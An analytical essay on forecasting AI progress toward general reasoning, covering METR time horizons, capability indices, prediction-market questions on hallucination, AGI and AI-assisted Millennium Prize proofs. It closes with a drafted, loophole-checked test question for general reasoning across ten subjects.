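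METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast, a plain extrapolation, and well below her second, which she revised upward after one surprising result. The comparison is rough because the November tasks are new and harder, and public models may lag behind unreleased ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less accurate. The institute asked it to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who underestimate a trend eight months ahead may also underestimate it over decades, which is a reason to think that 2050 is too late, though not a strong one, because the panel's AGI question also covers occupations that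 have little in common with METR's tasks.

### Capability indices

An index built from many benchmarks covers more than software. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. It may have sped up again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models have gained on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

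The AI Futures Project took this result very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that the use of AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

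One of their calculations uses the index directly to estimate how much each extra point adds to AI's contribution to software research. That amount has been growing, and they extend the growth in a straight line. This puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in December 2027 if they trust what staff report about their own productivity, or in July 2027 if they assume that AI gave no real help until a year ago. Their other simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extend the same recent burst of progress at a few companies, so they are less independent than they might seem.

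Any forecast from an index also depends on the index's scale. If three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 120, progress looks steady. On a scale that doubles with every ten points, the same results could be reported as 1, 2 and 4, and progress would look explosive. Both scales rank the models identically, and benchmark results alone do not show which one matches what people mean by ability. No score on either scale marks the arrival of general reasoning. The time horizon uses a natural unit, hours of human work, but it has no known threshold for general reasoning either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists among the time horizon's weaknesses that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any finite one would.

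The project's two milestones also differ in how much they indicate about generality. Developers have strong reasons to train their models in AI research, so a superhuman AI researcher could be a specialist. The forecast for all white-collar work depends on that specialist rapidly improving AI in every other field. Even if each skill needs separate training, automated researchers could do the training.

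### Why a trend in software may not describe general reasoning

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR warns against reading it this way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer by looking at the screen, though often with weaker data. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

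A horizon 100 times shorter than four hours is 2.4 minutes. METR attributes much of the difference to poor perception, so the difference does not show that the models reason worse when they use a screen. A horizon reflects reasoning together with everything else a task requires, and it can understate general reasoning as well as overstate it.

A more serious difficulty is that METR needs tasks that a program can mark, and developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating what models do in real work, METR would have to invent tasks more realistic than those the laboratories train on, which it admits is hard. A rising horizon, which the many-skills hypothesis also predicts, may therefore show that developers have trained their models on longer and longer software tasks.

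Tasks without automatic marking are a better test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included some. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models also had to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier the models were "clearly below the bar". So judgement is improving, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to draw a trend line for it, and its researcher Matt Putz expects drawing one to remain difficult.

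There is a similar gap in real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed on 79% of tasks that involve checking on training runs, but on only about 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Writing that code is programming, the subject models have practised most, so their performance is uneven within software as well as between software and other subjects.

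*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts figures like these into time horizons. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models from the capabilities index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

The gap looks larger at an 80% success rate than at 50%. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon must be around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks staff assign cannot be done as described. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85), but only 59% to reach 50%. Impossible tasks could therefore shrink the 80% horizon to minutes, even for a model that reasons well.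 After these allowances, the horizon is still perhaps ten times longer on tasks built for a benchmark than on tasks that arise at work.

General reasoning has to hold across subjects, so when it arrives depends on the slowest subject. If the horizon in software is 27 hours and the horizon in another subject is 100 times shorter, about 16 minutes, the second subject needs 6.6 doublings to reach 27 hours. That takes two years if its horizon, like software's, doubles every 3.6 months. If it doubles only once a year, because nobody can check answers automatically and training is slow, it takes until the middle of 2033.

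## Forecasting questions: turning general reasoning into something that can be settled

People who post forecasting questions are supposed to state in advance what would settle them. None of the questions below does this well for general reasoning as a whole, but several cover parts of it, and their flaws show what a better question should avoid.

A forecasting question has written rules for deciding the answer (resolution criteria), a closing date after which nobody can add a forecast, and a probability that combines the forecasts. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people enter a probability, or a range of dates if the question asks "when". The site combines the entries and gives recent ones more weight. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain 12 cents on a contract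 that costs 38 cents, and buying it pushes the price up. The price therefore works as the traders' combined probability. Manifold is a similar market that runs mainly on play money.

Questions about scores are the easiest to settle. In March 2025, 14 people answered Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), which had a deadline of 15 May. They put the chance at 18%, and the question resolved No. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. The penalty here was 0.18² ≈ 0.03, and it would have been 0.82² ≈ 0.67 if the question had resolved Yes. A single result is weak evidence about whether 18% was right, since events with that probability happen nearly one time in five.

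Other events, even simple ones, are harder to settle. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives an example. The rapper Cardi B danced in a Super Bowl halftime show but did not audibly sing, and people had traded more than $47 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform. Polymarket, a rival market, decided that she had performed, while Kalshi interpreted its own terms more conservatively. Whether a company has "fixed" hallucination is far more open to argument.

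### When is hallucination "fixed"?

The creator of the Manifold question *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* promised to judge at the deadline whether the problem still existed. The market put the chance of Yes at 5% in June 2025 and 8% that November. When traders asked for details, the creator offered several tests. The answer would be Yes if OpenAI claimed that a new model hallucinated 99% less often, or if a reputable article reported a 95% reduction. It would be No if the creator could make a model hallucinate by copying someone else's prompt.

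These tests can give opposite answers. A drop in a model's hallucination rate from 10% to 0.5% is a 95% reduction, but the model still hallucinates on about five of every 1,000 prompts, and any one of those five would be enough to resolve the question No. One trader also asked which earlier model the reduction should be measured against. Nobody needed to settle these points in 2025, because models still hallucinated often under any reasonable definition.

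In February 2026, traders on the sequel, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, put the chance at 40%. The question's creator had clarified in May 2025 that the whole product counts, including web search and citations. That rule makes sense for users, but web search greatly reduced false claims in OpenAI's tests, so better search could resolve the question to Yes without any improvement in the model's own judgement.

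The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked instead whether the problem would persist. A copy of his question, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems*, had only six traders by April 2025. They gave a 61% chance of Yes on 1 January 2027 and 42% on 1 January 2030. "Regularly" means often enough that "it matters", and the judge will use good benchmarks if any exist.

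The question's title refers to incorrect solutions, but its rules count only something "completely detached from reality" as a hallucination, so a mistake does not qualify. The difference matters for the first deadline, which is less than a month away. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 12% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, and the score counts an invented court case the same as a date that is off by a year.

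### General AI and the next advance

Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*? In February 2025, the median answer from 1,591 forecasters was 2026. By October 2025 it was October 2027, and by June 2026 Metaculus showed 23 June 2028. The expected date moved more than a year later while models improved rapidly.

The criteria probably explain much of this. As originally written, the question requires one system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore every room of an old Atari game. It also allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. Models trained on much of the web almost certainly exceed that limit, and developers have little reason to run the full set of tests. The forecast may therefore reflect when someone will bother to meet the criteria more than when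 a system will have the abilities.

Metaculus also has a question about a stronger form of general AI, but its criteria may instead be too weak. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question will not deserve to be called strong AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, could still meet the criteria.

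Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* is the question closest to forecasting a single breakthrough. Its creator admits that it is "fuzzy". The advance must differ in kind from earlier ones, so a smarter model would not count, but a near-infinite memory for text or an "autonomous agent API" would. In August 2025 the market gave a 75% chance of the advance arriving by the end of 2026. That included 10% for the first half of 2025, which had already ended. Either nobody had corrected an outdated estimate, or nobody could say whether the advance had happened. By late 2026 companies were running teams of autonomous agents. A trader could reasonably claim that this settles the question, but another could reply that agents are reasoning models with better software around them.

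### The Millennium problem question

The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of seven mathematical problems (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Six were still open when Metaculus published the question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). To settle the question, an AI must resolve one of the problems independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the result.

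In December 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus was January 2037, from 10 forecasters. In early 2025 the median was December 2033, from 14 forecasters, and in August 2025 it was August 2035 on Metaculus, from 18. In such a small group, a few new entries can move the median by years, so these changes are poor evidence that opinion about AI had shifted.

AI then helped settle two Millennium problems within three months. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The table compares both results with the Metaculus conditions.

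| Condition | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves a Millennium problem | Yes | Yes |
| AI worked independently | Arguable | Probably not |
| Peer-reviewed journal published it | Not yet | Not yet |

The Riemann proof was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude, even if Claude did most of the hard part. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack and guiding the work to the right setting, after which Claude pulled far ahead.

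OpenAI's result is more plausibly independent. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that its agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that checking it in Lean took another 17. But staff launched the effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on Navier–Stokes, partly using OpenAI's own coding tool. Buckmaster said he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. Few people would call the result independent if it had.

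Neither dispute matters yet, because the journal condition has not been met. Alpöge posted the Riemann proof as computer code on a personal website instead of writing a conventional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The Metaculus question should therefore still be open in December 2026, although Lean has verified both results.

### How much of the miss was the forecasters' fault?

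The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about seven years before December 2033, but that date was forecast for a journal article. The forecasters expected the proof itself to come earlier, by however long they thought publication would take. The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, suggests that this delay can be long. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians published detailed accounts of it between 2006 and 2008.

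| Assumed delay before publication | Implied date of the proof | Later than November 2026 by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | December 2032 | About 6 years |
| 3 years | December 2030 | About 4 years |
| 5 years | December 2028 | About 2 years |

The median also makes the forecast look worse than it was. The question's scale starts in January 2030, and in early 2025 the combined forecast put 39.3% of its probability before that. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2028 and the judges accept it as independent work, the outcome will fall in that earlier period, which forecasters gave a fairly high probability. Because the scale lumps all dates before 2030 together, it doesn't show whether a forecaster expected 2026 or 2029.

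Forecasts specifically for the Riemann hypothesis were off by more than any publication delay could explain. In November 2025 the Metaculus median for it was December 2059, as listed beside isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus projection was still in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and stood at 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters do not keep their entries up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance when asked about a proof within a 40-day window.

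Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has looser rules and had a higher forecast. It requires only a posted proof that most mathematicians accept, and in April 2026 traders gave a 29% chance that this would happen before 2027. But the market covers 129 conjectures, so many different results could resolve it Yes.

In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 20% to a collaboration between people and AI, 3% to AI alone and 75% to no proof. They correctly favored a collaboration as the solver but were too pessimistic about the date. The market also requires publication in a prestigious journal, so it could still resolve as "no proof" years after Lean verified a proof.

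The forecasters were therefore wrong about the mathematics by at least a couple of years, and probably more. The strict criteria may hide much of that error, because if a proof takes years to reach a journal, the official outcome falls closer to the forecast.

Kalshi's rules are stricter still, because its contracts pay only when the Clay Mathematics Institute announces a prize, according to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* In June 2026 traders put the chance of an announcement at 3% before 2027 and 38% before 2030. The institute normally waits at least two years after publication and then looks for broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026), a Japanese guide to the prizes. A trader who foresaw both proofs could therefore still have lost money on the earlier contracts. In its December statement,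 the institute defended the "unhurried" pace of its evaluations.

The Kalshi rules also require a "positive proof" and generally exclude counterexamples. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is a case in which the equations break down. Finding such a case is one of the two ways to solve the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*. Whether the result is a proof or a counterexample depends on how the original question is phrased, so who gets paid could depend on that phrasing too.

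Forecasters also underestimated progress outside mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own published forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

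Simply moving every date forward would not correct for this. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the market price for someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but the jump was an overreaction.

### Why a joint question is harder than its parts

Suppose someone wants to forecast whether AI will reach a high standard in mathematics, formal logic and avoiding hallucination by some date, and that the separate probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. These numbers are invented. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of all three is

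0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324

The three successes are unlikely to be independent, since the same companies work on mathematics, logic and hallucination. The chance of all three is at most 0.4, because the chance of failure on hallucination is 0.6. It equals 0.4 if success on hallucination always comes with success on mathematics and logic. It falls to 0.2 if the failures never overlap, because the chance of at least one failure is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8. So a forecaster who is sure of all three separate probabilities can still give any answer from 0.2 to 0.4.

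How the abilities are related determines where the answer falls in that range. Dividing the answer by 0.4 gives the chance that mathematics and logic succeed if hallucination does.

| Joint probability | Chance that mathematics and logic succeed if hallucination does | A story that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | Whatever cures hallucination also ensures success in the other two |
| 0.324 | 81% | The outcomes are independent |
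| 0.2 | 50% | Developers cure hallucination partly by making models too cautious to attempt hard problems |

A forecast near 0.4 would still not show that people expect a single advance, because they might expect one company to become rich enough to solve all three problems separately. A question about a single advance would need a rule for tracing the three improvements to one cause, which outsiders can rarely do for released models. Adding that condition can only lower the probability.

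Forecasters could also answer the middle column directly, as a conditional question. Software may soon make this easy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

Each vaguely worded part of a question also adds to the risk of a dispute. If each of three parts has a 10% chance of ending in a dispute over its criteria, and the disputes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

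### A question about general reasoning

A question that tests general reasoning directly avoids the need to combine three separate results. Here is a first draft.

**Before 1 January 2030, will an AI model score at least 0.75 in each of ten subjects under these rules?**

1. **Hidden tasks.** The developer gives an independent auditor a fixed copy of the model. Only then does a panel with no ties to AI companies choose the subjects and write 20 problems in each. At least five subjects must be ones where a program cannot check answers, such as law or history. Each problem includes any specialist facts it needs. Three specialists, working separately, must agree on the answer, and at least two of ten graduates from other fields must be able to reach it.
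2. **Variants.** Each problem has four versions that need the same reasoning. The model attempts each version once, and its score for the problem is the lowest of the four.
3. **Abstention.** Four of the 20 problems in each subject have no answer. A right answer or a justified abstention earns 1 point, an unnecessary abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. Every prompt states these values. The subject score is the average over its problems.
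4. **Fixed harness.** Every model uses the same published harness, which preserves its reasoning between steps but gives it no strategy and no internet access. Every model has the same budget.
5. **No task-specific training.** The auditor inspects the training records and disqualifies any model trained on material made to imitate the test.

A model just passes if it solves 18 of 20 problems in all four versions, abstains unnecessarily on one and gives a wrong answer on another, for a score of (18 + 0 − 3)/20 = 0.75.

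### Looking for loopholes

A model cannot get a high score by always abstaining or by always answering. If it always abstains, it earns points only on the four unanswerable problems and scores 4/20 = 0.2. If it solves all 16 answerable problems but never abstains, it also scores (16 − 12)/20 = 0.2.

However, the draft is too harsh on good models. A wrong answer scores four points less than a right one, so a model can get only one wrong per subject and still pass. A model that has a 3% chance of getting each problem wrong and never abstains unnecessarily would pass a given subject 88% of the time, but all ten only 28% of the time. The draft should use 100 problems per subject, 20 of them unanswerable. The same model could then get six wrong in each subject and still pass, and it would pass all ten about 73% of the time.

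Repeated attempts create the opposite risk. If 20 models take the test and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Requiring models to pass a second time, on new problems from a new panel, cuts this to about 5%. It also lowers the good model's chance of passing from 73% to 53%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

The ban on special training is hard to enforce. Enforcement hardly matters for the first test, because the panel chooses the subjects and writes the problems after the developer has handed over the model. But developers who take later tests will know the format. An auditor can search for copies of old problems but cannot easily tell whether a company made a million logic exercises for this test or for general training. Choosing new subjects each time would help, though a company could still train its model on abstention and the general style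 of question.

The question also allows a product that passes each problem to one of many specialist models. If such a system succeeds in subjects chosen after its developer has finished, it meets the definition of general reasoning used here, however it works internally. A Yes would not show whether one common ability or many separate skills produced the result. Because the problems supply their own facts, a model that passes could still invent court cases when asked to recall them. Adding questions that require recall would reveal this, but a model could then fail for lack of knowledge.

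The last loophole is the possibility that nobody runs the test. With 800 answerable problems, ten graduates per problem and 20 minutes per attempt, checking the difficulty alone would take about 2,700 hours of the graduates' time. If the question resolved No when the test wasn't run, forecasters would partly be predicting whether anyone would pay for it. The question should be cancelled, with no score for anyone, unless at least three leading developers have submitted a model by the deadline.
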